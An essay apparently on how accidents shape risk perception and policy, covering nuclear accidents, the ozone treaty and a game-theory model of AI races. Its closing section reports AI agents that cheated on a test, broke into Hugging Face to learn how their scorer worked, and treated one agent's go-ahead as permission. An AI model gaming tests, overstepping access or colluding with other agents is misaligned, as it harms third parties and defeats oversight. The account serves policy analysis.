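Some accidents cause alarm far out of proportion to the harm they do. The psychologist Paul Slovic gave the standard explanation in a 1987 article in *Science*, "Perception of risk". He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable or deadly they seemed. Most of the variation came down to two factors:

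- Dread: people see the hazard as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it hurts.
- Unfamiliarity: the hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects or poorly understood by science.

The more dread a hazard inspired, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. Experts judged risk by something close to the number of deaths per year. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th.

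Slovic also argued that accidents carry information about what may come next, which he called their signal potential. A train crash that kills many people can cause little wider alarm, because people understand trains and don't conclude that they are out of control. Even a small accident can cause great alarm if the technology is poorly understood and people think worse will follow. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. It killed nobody at the time, but it led to costly new rules for the whole industry because people took it as a sign that the operators did not have their technology under control.

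On this account, the public's fear is more reasonable than experts often allow. Someone who reacts strongly to an accident without casualties may be responding to what it reveals about future accidents, which is the measure of evidence used in the previous section. But signal potential depends on what people believe about a technology, so people who wrongly think that engineers don't understand it will see signals that aren't there.

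When experts disagree about an AI incident, they often disagree about its signal potential. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, asked what to expect from far more powerful models if developers could not contain this one. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety contractor at OpenAI, told TIME that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. She has audited systems like those used in nuclear plants, which are often physically cut off from the internet. Her account makes the break-in look more like the train crash, a familiar kind of failure with a known remedy, though it does not make OpenAI look any better. The two readings could both be true, since a careless company can also have a model that is hard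 to contain, but Hobbhahn's is far more alarming about the future.

Frontier AI seems to have the qualities that produce dread, and even its developers don't fully understand how their models work. Yet many people now use a chatbot every day to write emails, which makes the technology feel ordinary. They may not realise that familiarity with a chatbot is a poor guide to how a thousand agents behave when looking for a way out of a test.

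### Social amplification

Most people only hear about AI incidents from journalists, companies or friends. In a 1988 paper, "The Social Amplification of Risk", Roger Kasperson, Slovic and several colleagues compared society to a chain of relay stations. Scientists, reporters, officials, campaigners and acquaintances each receive information about a hazard, select some of it, add their own interpretation and pass it on, and each can make the danger seem larger or smaller. The public reaction then has effects such as lawsuits, lost sales and new laws, which can spread to other companies and even other technologies.

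A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, shows how large those effects can be. Scrap collectors broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and four people died from the radiation. More than 100,000 people went to be checked for contamination, and buyers elsewhere shunned the region's products. The same process can also reduce concern about a risk. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes thousands of lung cancer deaths a year but gets little attention.

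Information about an AI incident often reaches the public mainly through the company responsible for it. The company holds the logs, writes the first detailed account and decides whether to call the event a routine security problem or a warning. Journalists, rivals and safety campaigners then choose their own emphasis, as Axios did when it treated the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a warning about cybersecurity.

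The framework is useful for tracing how an incident became a scandal, or failed to, but it predicts little, because an analyst can explain any public reaction afterwards by saying that the stations amplified the risk or played it down. The word "amplification" also implies a true level of risk to compare with the public's reaction. Researchers can estimate that level for radon from cancer deaths, but experts disagree too much about the risk of losing control of AI to say whether the public is overreacting.

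### What message tests found

Dread alone does not drive opinion on regulating AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The paper's explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings from famous scientists, then rose in late August 2025 after news stories about AI and suicide.

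Slovic's respondents rated hazards that they already believed in, but an imagined catastrophe can be too remote to cause dread. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss the best counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which made nuclear war vivid to a large American audience. They argue that it worked because people knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If so, a real AI incident might make warnings about AI feel more real, as those memories did for the film.

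Some evidence for this came the following summer, when the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. It tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in separate groups. The July script cited warnings about catastrophic risk from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

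The result fits the near-miss experiments well, because the script explained how the break-in pointed towards something worse. But it is weak evidence. The published summary gives neither scores nor the number of participants, and other parts of the script changed between rounds, so there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from the break-in. The August version also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that it dehumanises them.

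Participants were also listening to a prepared message in a room where they had agreed to pay attention. Most had not heard the story weeks after it made headlines, which suggests that a very persuasive event can still reach few people. In July, they had supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The break-in made them more afraid of future AI, but that fear may not have been necessary for them to support these policies.

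### False alarms

Many people who warn about AI fear a "cry wolf" effect, in which each false alarm makes the public less likely to heed the next warning.

The evidence for this effect is mixed. In July 1996 people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast two months later, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied who left and who stayed. As Dillon recounts, they found that the needless evacuation for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions. But the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more of the recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent.

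The difference may arise because people can follow a hurricane on television for days and see why it missed them. With a tornado warning they have only minutes, and if nothing happens they may never learn how close the tornado came. AI warnings are like tornado warnings in this respect, because the public can't inspect a model and has to rely on what others say about the danger.

False alarms are also harder to identify in AI. A hurricane forecast can be checked within days, but a warning that AI might escape human control usually has no date by which it should come true. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A sceptic can call this a false alarm, while a supporter can argue that the nine months of checking were worthwhile. If a developer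 heeds a warning and fixes the flaw, nothing happens, so the warning also looks mistaken. People who issue warnings could avoid some of this ambiguity by stating what they expect, by when, and what would show they were wrong.

### Hurricanes, rockets and AI

The hurricane studies are an uncertain guide to AI because participants mostly made choices in imagined scenarios and because people understand hurricanes. Next year's hurricanes will be much like last year's, so surviving several is some evidence that one would survive another. AI models improve so quickly that last year's near misses may be poor evidence of how next year's will end. Being reassured by a near miss is therefore probably a worse mistake with AI than with storms, though nobody has run the equivalent experiments to see whether people make it as often.

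The comparison with spaceflight fits better inside AI companies, where engineers also work to tight schedules and deal with faults that have not yet hurt anyone. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test, which an O-ring cannot do, so a long run of clean test results is weaker evidence of safety than a long run of undamaged O-rings would have been. NASA also recovered nearly every booster it flew and could examine it for damage. An AI company mostly sees its own near misses, so it may think a fault is rare when its competitors have met it too.

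Finally, someone alarmed by an escaped AI model can do little alone except press a company or a government to act, whereas a family that takes a hurricane seriously can board up its windows or leave.

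## How events lead to new policy

*From crisis to reform* (Boin and 't Hart, 2022) reports that research does not support many politicians' belief that crises bring reform. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's chief of staff, expressed that belief during the financial crisis when he told journalists that nobody should let a serious crisis go to waste. Boin and 't Hart cite a 2021 study by Nohrstedt and colleagues, which found that disasters rarely change even disaster policy, and other work in which crises were neither necessary nor sufficient for policy change. Political scientists have several theories of why a few events do change policy, and the theories differ on when the change should come.

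### Kingdon's policy window

In the textbook picture, a government notices a problem, officials design solutions, and leaders pick the best one. John Kingdon studied the US federal government for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* and found that these things happen separately and in any order. He described three "streams":

- Problems: the few issues that people are paying attention to.
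- Policies: the proposals that specialists are working on, often for years.
- Politics: what leaders want and can get passed, given the national mood, elections and interest groups.

A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics come together for a short time. Somebody still has to connect them, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They may be legislators, lobbyists or officials, and they often have a favourite solution before they find a problem for it.

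Attention can shift to a new problem in a day, but a workable proposal takes far longer to develop. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) says a proposal must be technically feasible, fit the values of specialists in the field, have a tolerable cost, and be acceptable to the public and elected officials. Specialists circulate drafts and revise them until they meet these criteria. If they start only after a disaster, attention will probably have moved on before they finish.

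Kingdon's theory predicts that a major law passed soon after an event will usually be an old proposal, and that most policy windows will close unused. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) warns that a window can also close before a workable solution has enough evidence behind it. Kingdon thought even a major event may not hold attention unless it confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds". A ready proposal also helps keep the window open, because policymakers are more willing to spend time on a problem they know how to solve.

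Kingdon's framework is meant for ambiguous situations, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as ones where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. AI incidents fit this description. But the framework is better at explaining laws than at forecasting them, because an analyst can always find afterwards that the streams had met if a law passed, or that one of them was missing if it didn't. Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether researchers can make the metaphor precise enough to test.

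### Birkland's focusing events

A focusing event, as the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined it, is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. The timing matters because officials and companies can't agree on an account of the event, or keep it off the agenda, before the public hears about it. A near miss is not a focusing event, and an incident that a company discloses weeks later is a weaker one because the company has had time to prepare its account.

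Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most of the events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field, and some led interest groups to mobilise. Groups that wanted change tried to widen the issue, while others tried to contain it. He found in his wider research that the response to an event depended heavily on who was already organised. Seismologists and engineers used each earthquake to press for research and better preparation. Hurricanes had few such advocates, so Congress talked mostly about relief.

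Preparation for a new law can take years. Congress had argued about a general oil-spill law for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Seventeen months later, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required double hulls on tankers.

Birkland's theory therefore predicts a quick response only where an organised community wants one. If the opponents are equally well organised, an accident may only give both sides more to argue about. This seems a real possibility for AI, where both safety groups and the industry's lobbying have grown.

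### Long stability, then a burst

In their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy over decades shows long periods of small adjustments and occasional bursts of large change. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, after a theory in evolutionary biology. In quiet periods, a small community of officials, legislators and industry specialists runs a policy area. Its members share a favourable image of the subject and discount information that doesn't fit it. Agricultural policymakers, for example, once paid little attention to what pesticides did to the environment because they were trying to raise production.

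Discounted information doesn't go away, however. When a less favourable image catches on, other committees, agencies and courts take an interest, and each new participant attracts more attention. Policy may then change a great deal in a few years.

On this theory, the size of the policy response depends more on how much pressure has built up over the years than on the size of the event. Ten AI incidents without a new law are therefore weak evidence that the eleventh won't lead to one. But the theory does not predict when a major change will come, so it is of little use to anyone planning for next year.

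### Attention meets the cost of action

The economist Anthony Downs thought that public attention follows a cycle of its own, largely independent of how bad a problem is. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, gave the cycle five stages:

1. Before the problem is public: conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. Alarmed discovery: dramatic events wake people up, and they are confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly.
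3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would be expensive, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements they benefit from.
4. Decline: people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and a newer problem takes their attention.
5. Afterwards: attention stays low, with occasional revivals, but the institutions founded earlier mostly survive.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through this cycle if it hurt a minority, if a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and if it was not exciting to watch. Present harms from AI fit this description quite well. Most people who use a chatbot have not been harmed by it, and they would notice if a safety rule took it away.

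The theory implies that a measure is most likely to pass in the second stage, before people have thought about the cost, and that anything requiring continued public enthusiasm will fail. A new agency with its own staff and budget is more likely to last.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the height of public concern. In five areas where they could compare the periods before and after, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. This suggests that the government did not go back to ignoring those problems once it had started work on them.

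The measure is crude because it counts abolishing an agency as activity and doesn't show whether any agency did its job. Someone with a draft bill would most like to know how long a policy window lasts, but data grouped by decade can't show whether it is six weeks or three years.

### Officials, critics and blame

After a crisis, people fight over what it meant. In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell describe how officials and their critics both try to escape blame, strengthen their own position and promote policies they already favoured. Boin and 't Hart describe two stories that often emerge. In one, the crisis came from outside forces that nobody could have predicted or controlled, so the government should repair the damage and carry on. In the other, the crisis was a symptom of something deeply wrong, so the government should reform.

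It is hard to predict which account of a crisis will win, because this depends on how well the account fits the events, how skilful its supporters are and who is listening. In a sudden crisis, there may be little time to challenge whichever account takes hold. In a long crisis such as COVID-19, governments have to keep revising their account as evidence changes, and they gradually lose authority.

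In this theory, the decisive moment comes earlier than in the others. By the time a legislature debates a bill, people may already have settled on an account of the event that makes the bill seem necessary or irrelevant. This favours AI companies, because they usually give the first account of their incidents.

### Three nuclear accidents

Nuclear power offers a rough test of these theories, since three famous accidents led to very different international responses.

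In March 1979, mechanical faults and operator errors worsened a cooling failure at Three Mile Island, and the reactor partially melted down. Officials gave conflicting statements, and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident. President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny. Its report led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reform operator training, emergency planning and the design of controls. By December, the industry had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and compare their performance, so that managers with poor results had to face their peers.

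US utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s, and in 1977 Congress abolished the joint committee that had protected the nuclear industry for three decades. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the collapse of reactor building in the United States, therefore hit an industry that was already losing its political protection. This supports Baumgartner and Jones's account.

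After the Three Mile Island accident, France and the Netherlands sent observers, and several countries revised their training and emergency plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body for nuclear technology, reviewed its voluntary safety standards and began offering inspections on request. The accident did not lead to a treaty, however. Almost no radiation had escaped, and the United States could correct the faults in its own rules without other countries' agreement.

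A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected high radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Swedish pressure. Fallout contaminated land across much of Europe. Five months later, on September 26, governments adopted two binding conventions through the IAEA. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could send radiation across its borders, and the other sets out how countries can help each other in an emergency.

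Kingdon's theory explains this speed well. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, so nobody had to persuade it to join a Western organisation during the Cold War. The agency had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and in 1984 and 1985 it had published voluntary guidelines on the same two subjects. Its staff only had to turn those guidelines into treaties.

The conventions also required very little, and neither obliged any country to make a reactor safer. A binding convention on reactor safety came only in 1994, and it left most of the details to national governments.

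The struggle over blame for the Chernobyl accident went as Boin and his colleagues would expect. The Soviet government, which was responsible for the accident, gave the first full account of it at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986. Its officials said the operators were mainly at fault, and the IAEA's advisory group largely accepted this. The group did not revise its report until 1992, when it gave much more weight to flaws in the reactor's design.

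In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant. The accident received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, yet the IAEA's members adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed a stricter safety convention, but governments settled for a non-binding declaration in 2015. Most of the damage was inside Japan, and the conventions adopted after Chernobyl already covered notification and assistance, so the need for a new treaty was less obvious than it had been after Chernobyl.

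After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and share performance data. In 1989, three years after Chernobyl, operators worldwide founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, with inspections and data sharing modelled on INPO's. Even when an event changes practices in only one country, other countries can adopt those changes after a worse event.

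### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Industry fought regulation for a decade. In May 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Countries have since phased out about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

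The ozone hole is one of the best examples of a warning that led to action without visibly hurting anyone, though much of the work preceded its discovery. The UN Environment Programme had been organising talks for years, and governments had signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before the discovery became public. The chemical company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, concluded that it could sell substitutes and endorsed international limits in 1986. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, helped win over an administration that generally disliked regulation, and Mostafa Tolba, the UN programme's director, brokered compromises between governments.

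The Montreal Protocol also started with modest limits. It required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and let members tighten the limits as evidence improved. Within five years, members had agreed on a complete phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply.

Katja Grace argues that concern can build without an alarm. The Vienna Convention, a framework agreement on protecting the ozone layer, fits her argument because governments adopted it before the discovery of the ozone hole was published. Binding cuts to CFCs came afterwards, in the Montreal Protocol. The discovery probably made negotiators hurry, but it is hard to say how much it contributed, partly because scientists had not established that CFCs caused the hole when governments signed the protocol, and negotiators officially left the hole out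 of their calculations.

### Conditions for international agreement

People who study AI governance have drawn five conditions from cases like these. An event seems more likely to produce an international agreement if:

- a trusted international body with technical expertise already exists;
- the cause is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- the interests of the important governments and industries are aligned;
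- a workable solution is ready.

COVID-19 is a fifth case. The World Health Organization's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted one in 2025, but without the United States, and the agreement includes no direct power of enforcement. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each event meets the conditions.

| Event | Body exists | Clear cause | Harm crosses borders | Interests aligned | Solution ready | International result |
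|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Domestic only | No treaty |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not yet proved | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Montreal Protocol |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Partly | Non-binding plan |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Agreement without enforcement |

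These cases give only limited support for the conditions. An international body already existed for every event, so the table can't show whether having one makes a difference. The amount the IAEA did in five months is good reason to think it does, but that is evidence from a single case. A clear cause doesn't seem to be essential, since the ozone agreement came before the proof. Aligned interests match the results perfectly, but mostly because people judge whether interests were aligned by whether governments agreed. Harm that crosses borders has the best support, though that support comes from only five events.

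Five cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, which could combine in 32 ways. The cases are also famous, and cases often become famous because they led to new policy. Policy windows that closed without any change are harder to find. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and 'pragmatic engagement'* criticizes Kingdon's theory on similar grounds, using the Obama administration's 2009 change of policy towards Myanmar to argue that windows vary in size and may be harder to exploit than the success stories suggest. Countries also sometimes agree on new rules without a disaster, as they did with the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967.

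These conditions are still reasonable things to prepare, but AI governance currently falls short on most of them. No international AI body has standing and technical staff comparable to the IAEA's in 1986. Investigators may struggle to tell whether a model, its user or its developer caused a failure. The two leading countries also see each other as rivals, which makes aligned interests the hardest condition to meet.

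### Laws made in haste

A fast response to a crisis can be a bad one. Boin and 't Hart describe how pressure builds on officials until they think doing nothing is riskier than adopting a second-rate measure.

The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, giving the government broad new surveillance powers. Congress knew it was moving quickly, so it set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After reviewing them, it made 14 permanent. Expiry dates can limit powers adopted after a crisis, but only if legislators are willing to let those powers lapse.

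Preparing a policy before a crisis guards against careless drafting, but it can't ensure that a government chooses well. Germany's reaction to Fukushima is a disputed example. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors. Within days of the 2011 accident it shut the oldest ones, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. The vote largely restored a phase-out that an earlier government had negotiated in 2000, so most of the plan predated the accident. The economist Stephen Jarvis and two colleagues later estimated that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost electricity, and that most of the cost to society came from deaths due to air pollution. Many Germans still think the decision was right.

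Policymakers who wait for better evidence after an event may lose the chance to pass new policy. One compromise, modeled on the Montreal Protocol, is to pass a modest measure that creates an institution, then tighten or relax it as people learn more. For AI, compulsory incident reporting would be a sensible first step because it is cheap, easy to reverse and likely to improve the next decision. A detailed rule about how companies must build their models would be riskier, since engineers might abandon the design it covers within a year. The drawback of starting modestly is that the first measure may be too weak if the danger grows faster than the rules are tightened.

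The most dangerous hasty response to an AI disaster might be to build advanced AI faster.

### Why a warning might not slow a race

A government that sees an AI disaster may conclude that advanced AI is more dangerous than it thought. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that this belief alone will not slow an AI race.

The model has two players, such as the United States and China, competing to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. It uses five quantities:

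- V is the value of AGI if it works safely.
- π is the probability that it does.
- D is the cost of a disaster to each player.
- I is what the leader spends to deploy.
- S is the follower's share of the benefits.

The players expect to receive:

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The middle term of the leader's payoff, (1 − π)D, is the expected cost of disaster, and the follower bears exactly the same cost. A global catastrophe hurts both players, whoever caused it. To find the point where a player is indifferent between leading and following, Tan sets the two payoffs equal. The disaster term is on both sides, so it cancels, leaving:

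V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

If AGI is worth more than this threshold, each player would rather lead than follow. The formula for the threshold does not include D, so the players' beliefs about the size of a disaster do not affect it.

Suppose, for illustration, that safe AGI is worth 60 to the leader and nothing to the follower, deployment reduces the leader's payoff by 20, the chance of safety is 80 percent, and a disaster would mean a loss of 300 for each player. The leader expects 48 − 60 − 20, or −32, and the follower expects −60. Both expect to lose, but leading is better than following by 28. Now suppose both players conclude from a warning shot that a disaster would mean a loss of 600 each. The leader then expects −92 and the follower −120, so leading is still better by 28.

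In this example, a player prefers leading to following once AGI is worth more than 25, but doesn't expect to gain from leading until it is worth more than 100. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where rivals deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If a warning makes players believe a disaster would be twice as bad, the upper limit rises to 175 but the lower one stays at 25, so the race looks worse to them but doesn't slow down.

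A warning can even speed the race up if each player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Tan then adds a "saviour premium" to the advantage of leading:

D × (own probability of safety − rival's probability of safety)

A player that expects to prevent a disaster by deploying before its rival has more reason to hurry when the disaster looks worse. If it puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80 percent and its rival's at 77 percent, its threshold for deploying falls from 25 to 13.75. If a warning then doubles how bad it believes a disaster would be, the threshold falls to 2.5. Several heads of AI companies have justified their work this way.

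The same formula shows how a warning could help. A company whose own model caused the incident might decide that it is less safe than its rival. The premium would then be negative, and the larger the company believed a disaster would be, the more cautious it would become. The same event could slow that company and speed up its competitors.

Tan focuses on warnings that raise D, but an accident may also lower people's confidence that AGI will be safe. If both players in the example cut their estimate of π from 80 to 50 percent, the threshold rises from 25 to 40, because the prize becomes less likely. So even in this model, a warning about how often AI fails can cause some delay.

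### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that a player's rival will deploy if the player doesn't. Tan states explicitly that the race is already under way and that a player chooses between leading and following. In the example above, if both players could agree to hold back and each received zero, neither would want to break the agreement, because deploying brings an expected loss of 32. A warning that raised D would make the agreement more stable. Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide before the race whether to cooperate. In that paper's model, restraint can hold once the expected harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

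The two models therefore differ more in their assumptions about trust than in those about disasters. A frightening event may help governments stop racing if they can check what their rivals are doing, but it may not if they can't. Tan thinks monitoring would calm the early part of a race but could make the end more dangerous, since a country that saw its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system.

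The threshold also depends heavily on the follower's share of the benefits. In the example the follower gets nothing, as Tan expects in a race whose winner dominates everyone else. If the follower got 30 percent, the threshold would rise from 25 to 62.5, and at 50 percent nobody would have a reason to hurry. AI companies have so far tended to catch up with one another within months, so the assumption that the follower gets nothing may be the model's weakest, though Tan would reply that AGI will be different.

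D also cancels only if a disaster is equally bad and equally likely no matter who deploys. In a nuclear standoff, a country can avoid war by not attacking, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. A leader in AI may likewise be able to avoid the harm from a smaller disaster by waiting. If an unsafe system mainly wrecked the leader's own economy, D would no longer cancel, and a warning would give the leader a reason to wait.

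Tan places the current race between the United States and China inside the suicide region, but does not estimate the quantities needed to show this. The model is best read as an explanation of how a rational government could ignore a warning, but as weak evidence that one will.

### What liability would change

Liability can break the symmetry because only the leader pays it. A penalty for unsafe deployment therefore does not cancel, and it raises the threshold. In the example, a penalty of 100 raises it from 25 to 50. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2D, or 600, would raise it to 175, the level that a planner who cared equally about both players would choose. The penalty must be twice D because the leader ignores its rival's loss, and the loss it bears itself cancels.

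No company or country could pay a penalty of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and after a large enough catastrophe no court would be left to collect it. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit money beforehand, through an escrow account or catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the formula, however, the leader pays the penalty only when deployment is unsafe. Losing 120 for certain would deter uncertified deployment in the example as much as a one-in-five chance of losing 600, so the deposit could be much smaller than the 2D rule implies.

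Even a large deposit might not deter a government that expected to lose its independence by coming second. Tan therefore also proposes a windfall clause, an agreement to share the benefits of AGI. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 43 percent would have the same effect as the full penalty, though the winner might not keep the promise.

Tan concludes that a warning shot will slow the race only if it leads governments to adopt measures like these. National laws may not be enough. If only American developers faced the penalty, their threshold would rise but China's would not, and in the model China would then deploy first. Liability would have to bind both rivals, which would require negotiating an international agreement while each side still suspects the other of racing.

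## The Hugging Face break-in and the political response

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face told its users that an autonomous AI system had moved through its computers over a weekend. The system had carried out more than 17,000 recorded actions and accessed some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Tampering would have been far more serious, because developers worldwide download and build on them. The company's AI tools had raised the first alarm, and its staff used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days.

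OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on July 20 and disclosed this the next day. OpenAI (2026) first said that several models, running with fewer safeguards than its customers get, had been trying to obtain solutions to a test of hacking skill, but it gave few other details. According to Fortune (2026), AI executives demanded more information, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the incident on July 23. A week after the disclosure, OpenAI added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services. The most capable model involved was a research prototype that the company had never meant to release.

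The best account of the motive came on August 26 from Wijk and colleagues. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, a safety research group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents had a task that was impossible to solve because of an error in the test. They had worked out the expected answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

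Some agents noticed that the attack went beyond their task and joined in anyway. Others refused, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then accepted another agent's go-ahead as permission.

The investigation was independent, but it had limits. OpenAI chose which dates the team could study and could redact anything that was not already public. The team had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that it called unreliable, and it did not examine the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. It stood by its conclusions, but admitted that some of its editing and redaction decisions were influenced by a worry that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. The conclusions are good evidence of what the agents were trying to do but weaker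 evidence of how much else happened.

### Loss of control, poor security or hype

People disagreed about the break-in within days, when almost nobody outside OpenAI knew much about it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research saw it as a failure to control AI and a bad sign for stronger models, while Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute attributed it to a badly sealed test environment. The August reports support both interpretations.

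Khlaaf's reading explains how the agents got so far. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, since the company had by then improved its monitors using lessons from the incident. OpenAI also found that running a model with ChatGPT's instructions and tools could cut the rate at which it broke into surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. The company already had much of what it needed to prevent the attack but was not using it on these tests.

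Poor security does not explain why about 700 agents took part. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that the training had gone on to reward it. A stronger sandbox would have contained the agents, but they would still have been willing to attack a third party for a better test score. That willingness should worry people who expect future models to be better at escaping.

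In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) rejected the story of a rogue AI and argued that the real lesson was how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. OpenAI's first statement gives her some support. It described the attack as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and closed by encouraging security teams to apply for access to the company's restricted hacking models. Parts of it could be read as advertising. But Klonick was writing in July, four weeks before the investigators published what the agents had written to one another. The investigators' evidence that agents recognised a boundary and crossed it doesn't depend on how OpenAI described the attack.

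These readings matter because they lead to different laws. Someone who fears a loss of control may want limits on how capable models become, while someone who blames poor security will want inspections of test environments. Someone who blames hype might simply apply existing law to a company that damaged somebody else's property. Regulators may not have to choose between these readings for their next step, because compulsory monitoring of models under test makes sense whether the agents were dangerous or OpenAI was careless.

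### Open-weight models and other old disputes

Both companies also brought the break-in into arguments they were already having. One concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. It advised other defenders to have such a model ready.

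Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote in a comment that OpenAI published with its disclosure that the incident proved what the company had "long believed", that AI safety needs openness and broad access to AI for defenders. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models. OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, warned in August that open-source models would soon have capabilities like those of its agents, and that others might deliberately use them for attacks.

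The break-in does little to settle the debate over open weights. The attacking models were closed, and the company running them could have monitored them and had the power to shut them down, so the attack is poor evidence that open weights are the main danger. Hugging Face's experience did show that defenders may need a model without commercial filters. But they could get one without open weights, and OpenAI soon gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams.

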